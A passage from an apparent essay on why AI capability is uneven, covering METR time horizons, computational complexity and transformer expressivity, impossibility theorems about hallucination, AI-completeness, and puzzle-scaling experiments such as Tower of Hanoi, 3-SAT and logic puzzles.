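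The comparison partly reflects the choice of 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received, and even a small share of such tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks people give the earlier model, which has a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6, can't be done as described. To reach 80% overall, it has to solve 94% of the others. Its 80% horizon drops from 1.2 hours to 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon only drops from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. Impossible tasks could therefore account for part of the gap that Naam reports, and comparing 50% horizons would help show how much. The lower figure is still arguably the right one for someone deciding what to delegate, because they can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

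The November update also tested work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update included only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

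Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, it had rated models "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard for work that METR would use. A count of useful designs would have shown no progress, because it was zero in both years.

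## Computational hardness classes and AI-complete tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures difficulty by how quickly the number of computing steps grows as a problem gets larger, regardless of whether a person or an AI model is solving it. Some researchers have argued that this second measure predicts where AI fails, which would mean that capability has a threshold no amount of training could move.

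### P, NP and reductions

In the 3-SAT problem, you get a list of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each condition names at most three variables. The question is whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ settings, which is about a million for 20 variables and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. But you can check any one setting quickly by going through the conditions.

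P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and nobody knows whether it is in P.

A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose you want to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Each country gets three variables, one for each colour, and a condition that at least one of them is true. Each border gets three conditions, which stop the neighbours from both being red, both green or both blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a 3-SAT problem with 150 variables and 410 conditions, and any setting of the variables that meets every condition gives a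 colouring. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore colour maps fast too, so 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) says that Sudoku, jigsaw puzzles and the travelling salesperson problem (finding a short route through a set of cities) are too. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Almost all complexity theorists assume that P does not equal NP, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

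### Worst cases and enormous inputs

Complexity classes such as P describe the worst case. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT quickly on all but one input in a billion would not show that 3-SAT is in P. The classes also describe how running time grows with input size, which can be a poor guide to how long an algorithm takes in practice. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, even though the first is exponential and the second is polynomial.

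An algorithm can have a better growth rate without being faster in practice, as a recent result shows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the worst-case time for problems like 3-SAT is exponential (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026 an internal Claude model disproved it by finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n* (Anthropic, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a similar result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that an input needs $2^{131,071}$ variables or conditions before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every setting. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis can no longer rely on it, but OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits into a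 computer.

### With and without written steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every piece of text can draw on the pieces before it. A model that has to answer immediately therefore performs the same number of sequential steps whether the question contains ten facts or ten thousand.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results limit transformers without written steps to a small class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with polynomially many components and a fixed depth. Each component counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. Such circuits can add and multiply long numbers and sort lists. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, transformers limited to TC⁰ can't always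 tell whether two points in a network are connected. Longer routes take more rounds of work to follow, but the number of layers stays the same.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied models that write out intermediate steps. Each piece of text a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so writing ten thousand pieces gives it ten thousand passes and a place to keep partial results. On the network problem, the model can write down each point it reaches and continue from there. In the general proofs, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each piece of text records one of the machine's moves, and the model adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position on the tape.

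| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | Adding two long numbers |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P | Whether two points in a network are connected |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can | 3-SAT, by trying every setting |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes the result in the middle row to Merrill and Sabharwal. The result applies to idealised models that accept inputs of any length and whose numerical precision grows slowly with that length. It describes what a model could do with some choice of parameters, which training may never find.

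The mug exam allows a rough comparison with real models in 2026. Extra reasoning helped GPT-6.2 Astra much more on mathematical and rule-following questions than on vision. This fits the theory, because following rules in order requires steps. But the questions are short, so the theory doesn't rule out answering them immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra still solved more than half of the rule-following families while writing almost nothing, and not every model needed the extra reasoning.

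Tools don't enlarge P, because a model with enough written steps could carry out a program itself, but they do make large computations practical. A method from the 1960s finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, which a laptop can run in seconds. A model that wrote one token per step would need 400 times the million-token limit that some models have, and with an error rate of one in a million steps, it would make about 400 mistakes. People may also be unable to solve every problem in P without pencil and paper, and Aaronson asked in 2011 whether these should count when we judge what an unaided human mind can compute.

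### An argument for a hard limit

The simplest argument from computational hardness is that an AI system must fail at an NP-hard task because it can carry out only efficient computations.

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) put the limit on what language models can do much lower than NP-hardness. They estimate that a transformer performs about *N*² × *d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, regardless of the prompt's content. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt whether the user asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. They argue that a model can't carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs. They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that need *n*³ or more operations, and that a second model can't check the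 first one's work.

Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, by which more time always allows a computer to solve some problems that it couldn't solve with less. So for any fixed budget of steps, there are tasks beyond it. This is true and applies to every computer, and to every person with a deadline. The difficulty is in showing that particular tasks are beyond a model's budget, and their examples mostly give the cost of one method instead of the cost of the task:

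- They say that a model can't work out how many strings of length *k* are possible with *n* tokens, because listing them all takes too long. But the answer is *n* multiplied by itself *k* times, and nobody has to list anything.
- The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. Faster methods have existed since the 1960s, and OpenAI's models found one in 2026 that takes about *n*^2.25 steps, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*.
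- Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes one by one. The method from the 1960s needs 400 million steps.

The matrix example also fails by the paper's own formula. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2*n*² numbers, so *N* is at least 2*n*² and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is always more than *n*³.

The larger problem is that a model that writes out its reasoning performs many passes, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, polynomially many passes are enough for every problem in P, including those that take *n*³ steps. Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for believing that reasoning models don't escape the limit they describe. The first is that each pass still does the same limited amount of computation. By that reasoning, ordinary computers couldn't perform long calculations either, but they do, by repeating instructions far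 simpler than a pass through a transformer. The second is that real models can't write enough tokens for very large tasks, for which they cite experiments with puzzles. That is correct, but it limits the size of the tasks a model can do, and the limit rises whenever somebody gives the model more tokens or a tool.

They also concede that several language models working together can do more than a single model can. It is hard to see why several models that read each other's notes would escape the limit if one model that reads its own notes doesn't.

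Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking conflicts with the definition of NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. If you ask for a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres, anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. Sikka and Sikka instead asked whether a route is the shortest possible, and nobody knows a way to check this that is always quick. The difference matters in practice because a system like B benefits from retries when its answers are easy to check.

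### Do NP-hard tasks have to defeat AI?

The three-step argument treats a problem as a single task, but users bring particular instances. Some instances are very hard for one solver and trivial for another, partly because only one of them notices the instance's structure. Aaronson's example is the claim that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes, one to a hole, written as a satisfiability problem. The standard programs of 2011 would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees immediately that the pigeons can't fit.

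Users may also accept an answer that is good but not optimal. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need the shortest route. If a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. But approximation also has limits, and an AI system recently proved one of the most important results about them.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point must get one of *k* colours, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find. You pick a colour for one point, follow the links, and try another colour if you reach a contradiction, so a connected network takes at most *k* tries. Khot conjectured that even a small share of unsatisfiable rules makes the problem extremely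 hard, so that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where 99% of the rules can hold together from networks where at most 1% can.

This hardness carries over to many other problems. One is Max-Cut, in which you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard efficient method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

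On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by one of its models, along with a version that can be checked mechanically by the program Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that rumours had reached Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the conjecture, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before OpenAI's proof came out. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in January he had expected a proof in 10 to 20 years. Aaronson quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without help from AI, but also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". The paper also gives direct proofs for Max-Cut and related problems that don't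 rely on the conjecture.

So settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help, because for some problems, approximation past a certain quality is as hard in the worst case as an exact answer. But the way this result was found counts heavily against the three-step argument, because searching for proofs is itself NP-complete. In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can check each line of a proposed proof quickly, but trying every string of *n* symbols takes around 2ⁿ attempts, which is infeasible for 1,000 symbols. Yet according to Anthropic, a Claude model found its 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. If NP-hardness meant that AI had to fail, models should have failed at research mathematics like this. The model did far less searching than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts,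 so it must have used structure that brute force ignores.

All of this is compatible with P ≠ NP, since none of it shows that models can find every short proof. If P ≠ NP, any efficient method will fail to prove some statements that have short proofs. Nobody knows how many of those statements mathematicians care about, so Gasarch couldn't have used the complexity classes to predict which conjecture would be settled, or when.

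Aaronson writes that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that experience suggests it is at least as hard for humans as for computers. For example, nobody factors 500-digit numbers in their head. Even a sound argument from hardness would therefore apply to both people and models, so it couldn't explain jaggedness, which is a difference between the two. In 2011, Aaronson thought people might still be ahead on search problems with higher-level structure, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms, but models now design faster algorithms too.

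The weaknesses of current models are also at the wrong end of the hierarchy. Counting is the basic operation of the circuits that define TC⁰, the smallest class mentioned here, while proof search is NP-complete. Models from the same period have proved famous conjectures and miscounted mugs. (Picking out the mugs in a picture comes before counting them, and nobody has a neat mathematical definition of that problem, so it has no known class.)

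### Answering every wording correctly

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove a different impossibility result, about consistency. They consider an AI that always answers and tries to give the right answer to every wording of a question. On some collections of simple arithmetic problems, such an AI will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. But if each problem has only one fixed wording, there is an AI that gets them all right.

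One problem from Bastounis and colleagues is about a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. To finish as soon as possible, she should have only the faster treatment, for two seconds. This is easy to work out when the rates are written as numbers. The difficulty arises because the researchers let the question describe each rate by a computer program that calculates it to any requested accuracy.

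That makes it possible to construct a case in which any recommendation the AI gives is wrong. The second rate is 1/2, and the first comes from a program that contains a copy of the AI. The program gives values closer and closer to 1/2 while it simulates the AI on this same question. If the simulated AI recommends only the second treatment, the program settles on a rate slightly above 1/2, which makes the first treatment faster. If it recommends any of the first treatment, the program settles slightly below 1/2, which makes the second treatment faster.

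Bastounis and colleagues show that such questions don't have to be more than a few thousand characters longer than the AI's own program. For a language model with billions of parameters, that limit still allows extremely long questions, but they add that the AI also fails on shorter ones. No checking program can reliably detect the errors. Even one that makes random choices does no better than a coin flip on at least one input.

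The theorem applies to any computer program that always answers, not just language models. Unlimited time doesn't help, so the theorem doesn't involve a hardness class. It also sets no limit on how rare the errors can be. An AI could be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be right on every question that anyone will ever ask it. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) sums up this reply. The families in the mug exam test ordinary rewording, and the paradox doesn't prevent a model from scoring 100% on them.

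Bastounis and colleagues also offer a useful remedy. They prove that an AI can accept every wording of a question and never be wrong if it may say "I don't know". Given a time limit, it either returns a correct answer with an explanation or says it doesn't know. With enough time, it answers every question in the collection that has a single right answer.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove another theorem of this kind in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), but they acknowledge that it doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. Miscounting mugs is presumably an error of that sort.

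### AI-complete tasks

People usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete". Researchers have applied the term to tasks such as translation and understanding images, which seemed to require the rest of human knowledge. They did so without a proof, which NP-completeness requires.

Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir tried to make the idea precise in *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007). They imagine a human-assisted Turing machine, a computer that can ask a person questions while it works, and measure a problem's difficulty by how much work the machine and the person each do. Suppose the machine has to label 10,000 photographs. If it must ask about each one, the person's work grows with the number of photographs. If it can learn to label the rest from 200 examples, the person's work stays at 200 labels even for a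 million photographs. On this measure, a task can pass gradually from people to machines as the machines need less help.

Roman Yampolskiy's definition, in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013), is closer to the original analogy. A problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem people can solve reduces to it in polynomial time. It is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. Yampolskiy starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can ask any question a person could answer, so a machine that always passes must be able to answer all such questions. To show that another task is AI-complete, you reduce the Turing test to it.

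The analogy is weak here because hardness classes describe growing inputs, while a conversation between people has a limited length. In 2011, Aaronson allowed a generous 10²⁰ bits for such a conversation. A table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that length would pass the Turing test. The table would be finite, though too large to fit in the universe, so any real obstacle must lie in the resources a program needs. Aaronson also doubted that it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of unlimited length, and without that extension, "polynomial time" has no clear meaning.

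Still, the definition implies that solving one AI-complete task would solve all the others. This is true of NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give a fast way to colour maps, using the conversion above. Something similar is at least imaginable for translation. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, where "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, a translator has to know which of them is too big before choosing the pronoun. A converter could encode other yes-or-no questions in sentences like this, so that a perfect translation program's choice of pronoun would give the answer.

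The supposedly AI-complete tasks were instead solved one after another, over more than a decade. In 2015 a Microsoft program made slightly fewer errors than a human tester at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and in 2016 Google began to translate with a neural network whose output was good enough for everyday use. Neither program could hold a conversation. Even GPT-5.5, a far more general system, solved the Erdős conjecture with a hint but made almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

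Defenders of the label can reply that these programs didn't solve the tasks. If 98% of sentences needed only vocabulary and grammar, and the other 2% needed common sense or knowledge of the subject, a program with only vocabulary and grammar would score 98% but fail on the sentences that make translation AI-complete. Similarly, a problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy. The reply also fits some of the evidence on images, since the best models understand most pictures and consistently fail on a few.

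But it requires a decision about what "solved" means. If a system has to get every case right, no human translator has solved translation either. In a story, a professor could pick up either her key or her pencil, depending on whether P equals NP, and then put "it" in her bag. The correct French pronoun would depend on an open problem. By that standard, translation would fail Yampolskiy's first condition, that people can solve it. If the system only has to match good human translators, solving translation means reaching a certain success rate on a certain mix of sentences, which systems can approach gradually without gaining any other ability.

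A weaker prediction is still plausible: systems that handle the rare hard cases of one task will tend to handle those of others. The correlations between benchmarks in different categories give it some support. The mug exam supports it less, because extra reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-6.2 Astra's failures with rules but not its failures with pictures.

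## Puzzles that can be made harder step by step

Hardness classes don't predict the size at which a particular model will start to fail, but researchers can find it by enlarging one kind of puzzle a little at a time. Every puzzle in the series has the same rules, so the resulting curve, unlike METR's, doesn't mix unrelated kinds of work.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on progressively harder versions of three tasks, which were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

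The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the written working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that these models mostly match parts of a problem to calculations they have already seen, rather than learning a general method. Their evidence was that the partial calculations behind right answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers.

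Their second explanation is that errors accumulate, as in the *pⁿ* formula, but they also allow for lucky recoveries. Let *ε* be the chance that a step turns a right intermediate result into a wrong one, and *c* the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. The probability *s* of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

$$s_n\le(1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

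and the upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*) as *n* grows. With *ε* at 1% and no recovery, success goes to zero. If *c* is also 1%, the limit is one half, however long the problem. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* is tiny, because a wrong number in the middle of a multiplication rarely leads to the right product. That's reasonable for a model that never rereads its work. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024, often do go back and correct themselves, so the assumption needed a new test.

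### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models at Apple on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Accuracy near zero from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers by sliding forward or jumping over one of the other colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
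| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The main comparison was between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models pulled ahead. On large ones, both failed almost every time. (No successes in 25 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.)

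The reasoning models also began to write less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the models were given the solution algorithm.

Within each puzzle, the models failed more often as the number of moves grew, but the number of moves didn't predict which puzzles they would find harder. They solved Tower of Hanoi more than half the time when it took roughly 100 moves, yet failed River Crossing when it took 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models hadn't seen the larger river puzzles in training because the web has few examples of them.

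### Which objections held up

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple researchers had counted models as failing these impossible puzzles. They dropped those sizes from a revised version of their paper, but replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

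Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are easy despite their size, because two pairs can row across and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across after 197 crossings, with nobody ever separated from their agent. Accuracy was lowest with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work, so in this puzzle it didn't collapse with size.

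The objection about output limits held up less well. Lawsen estimated that a move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the full solution to 12 disks but not 13. He acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, and suggested that they chose to stop early. Some did write that they were cutting the list short. But on eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, when the model still had space left. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model made 22 correct moves on seven disks, then put a disk on a smaller one, and wrote at move 63 of 127 that it had finished. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the pressure on length by having Gemini produce only a few moves per request, it still failed consistently from about eight disks.

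In his other experiment, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. This objection holds up, and it means the models failed because they can't carry out the method by hand for long, even though they know it. That also explains why supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it is little evidence of reasoning. That is fair, but it applies to their own test too, since a model that remembers the method doesn't have to work it out.

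Their Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret. The algorithm they supplied for this puzzle tries moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model following it still had to search. Failure could come from poor searching as easily as from poor execution.

### Puzzles of one size that need more or less search

Enlarging a puzzle usually makes the solution longer and harder to find at the same time. Random 3-SAT problems allow researchers to vary the search while keeping the number of variables fixed. Each condition excludes one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random setting meets it with probability 7/8. With *n* variables and *m* conditions, the average number of solutions is

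$$2^n\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

A random puzzle with 10 variables has on average about 71 solutions with 20 conditions, 3 with 43 and 0.02 with 80. With few conditions, a solver finds a solution easily. With very many, it soon runs into contradictions and can conclude that there is no solution. In between, a partial setting of the variables can go many steps before it contradicts a condition, and the solver then has to go back and try another. For large problems, the chance that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around 4.27 conditions per variable, which is also where standard programs take longest. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) also argues for testing models near this ratio because surface patterns there are little help in predicting the answer.

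In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave models about 5,000 such problems with up to 10 variables. In one version, the model chose dishes for a group of people who each had likes and dislikes. Accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other ordinary models fell to about 10% near the critical ratio and was much higher on either side of it. If problem length had been the main difficulty, accuracy should have kept falling as the researchers added conditions.

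Part of that recovery may be guesswork, though. A long list of conditions nearly always has no solution, so a model can be right just by associating length with "no". DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the critical ratio than the others did in the easy regions. In its written reasoning, it tried settings, noticed conflicts and backtracked. When it failed, it had often stopped before exploring every branch or lost track of a condition. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible settings, so these failures aren't explained by the exponential growth in the number of settings that makes 3-SAT hard in theory.

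Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on pairs of nearly identical problems, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only if a model got both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% by ordinary scoring but zero on this measure, and many of the models leaned heavily towards that answer. The models, which included GPT-5, showed very limited ability on 3-SAT problems with more than about 25 variables. But GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored very high on 2-SAT problems with more than 50 variables, because these need less search. A 2-SAT condition names only two variables, so making one false settles the other, and the solver can follow a chain of consequences with little backtracking.

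Logic puzzles show a similar pattern. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 puzzles about houses and their occupants, in 25 sizes. With *N* houses and *M* attributes there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, so four houses and five attributes give nearly eight million. The researchers also counted how often a standard solving program backtracked on each puzzle. A count of zero usually means the clues lead straight to the answer. Most models struggled beyond about ten million arrangements or 20 backtracks.

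Overall, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles (slightly overstated, since this is the best of three runs) and R1 solved 78.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models, solved 36.2%, but only 4.0% of those with at least a million and fewer than ten billion arrangements. The numbers of arrangements and backtracks both tend to rise with grid size, so Lin and colleagues separate the effects of size and search less cleanly than the 3-SAT experiments do.

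### Three causes of the same drop

Accuracy could fall steeply because small errors add up, because the model has too little room to reason, or because its method stops working. The effect of small errors is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move wrong 0.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never recovers from a mistake.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
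|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Success rate | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

The model's reliability on each move stays the same as disks are added, but on a chart its success rate would seem to collapse at eight or nine disks, only because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

The position of the first mistake in Apple's data suggests that the error rate isn't constant. A first mistake around move 45 with eight disks would imply an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Its mistakes must have been more frequent in larger puzzles or concentrated on particular moves.

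Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 with the randomness in its word choice removed. It collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, where its accuracy with randomness had been 18.2%. This shows that unlucky word choices didn't cause the collapse. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes, so the test doesn't rule out accumulating errors as the cause.

Error rates rise partly because models are influenced by their own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. The task requires no planning or knowledge from training. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited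 the record of earlier turns. Models were much more accurate at turn 100 when the record had no errors, and they did worse as the researchers inserted more. Larger models were no less affected, but reasoning models didn't have this problem.

The same task shows the effect of giving a model too little room to reason. When a single turn contained several words, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four additions without writing out its steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. The drop came later because R1 could write more, as expected if lack of room was the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps before its chance of a faultless run fell below one half, and GPT-5 reached over 2,100. At a constant error rate, that is one mistake in about 620 steps and one in about 3,000. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the Apple results show failures of execution. The running-total results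 make that plausible, though tracking disks on three pegs is harder than adding.

The third cause, a method that stops working, sometimes changes the kind of mistake a model makes. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2, trained on such puzzles, solved 21% to 25% of those within its training range and none of the larger ones. Within the range it mostly failed by looping, and beyond it by making illegal moves. It had learned which moves were legal only for the sizes it had seen. Another small model declined more gradually, solving 84%, 84% and 75% at sizes 8, 9 and 10, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain GPT-2's drop.

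Retrying whole puzzles is a poor way to tell whether models fail on harder puzzles because small errors accumulate or because they have reached a real limit. Lin and colleagues found that even 128 attempts didn't remove the decline on logic puzzles. But if small errors had reduced the success rate to 0.01%, 128 attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to only 1.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from a real limit.

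Voting on each step separates the two much better. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. The wrong answer then wins on about one step in 1,500, or one in 2.3 million if the required lead is six. If the model is instead wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 77% with a lead of three and 92% with a lead of six.

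In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both situations. They gave each model the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. Meyerson and colleagues had already used step-by-step voting to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error, so a system built this way no longer collapses at eight disks.

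Nearly every step in Checker Jumping was easy, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 did so with 15. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. More votes wouldn't have helped, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

The models were capable of even these steps. They typically erred by dropping or adding a checker when copying a long row of identical letters, and different models failed at largely different steps. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier and continued through it. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models predict eight moves ahead from overlapping starting points and combined the predictions. This raised o4-mini's score from zero to 76% on puzzles with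 13 checkers of each colour.

GPT-5.2 reached 80% on the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves. The accuracy of the models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves, though they had to produce the whole solution in one reply. Each solution at the 17-checker size took GPT-5.2 about 44 million tokens. Numbering the checkers might help while using fewer tokens, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

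## Why capability is uneven

The models that worked through hundreds of checker moves tended to fail by dropping a letter while copying a row of identical letters. Several explanations for such lapses predict failures on different tasks, so experiments can test them against each other. However, most of the controlled experiments used small open models rather than the leading ones.

### Rewards that a program can compute

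After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Doing this millions of times requires a fast automatic grader, such as a program that runs code against tests.

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says this kind of practice requires that the model can start again, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. He thinks this makes the frontier jagged. Mathematics, code and puzzles with right answers should advance fast, perhaps beyond the best experts, while creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense lag. In a later passage, which Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy adds that models trained this way developed strategies that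 look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations.

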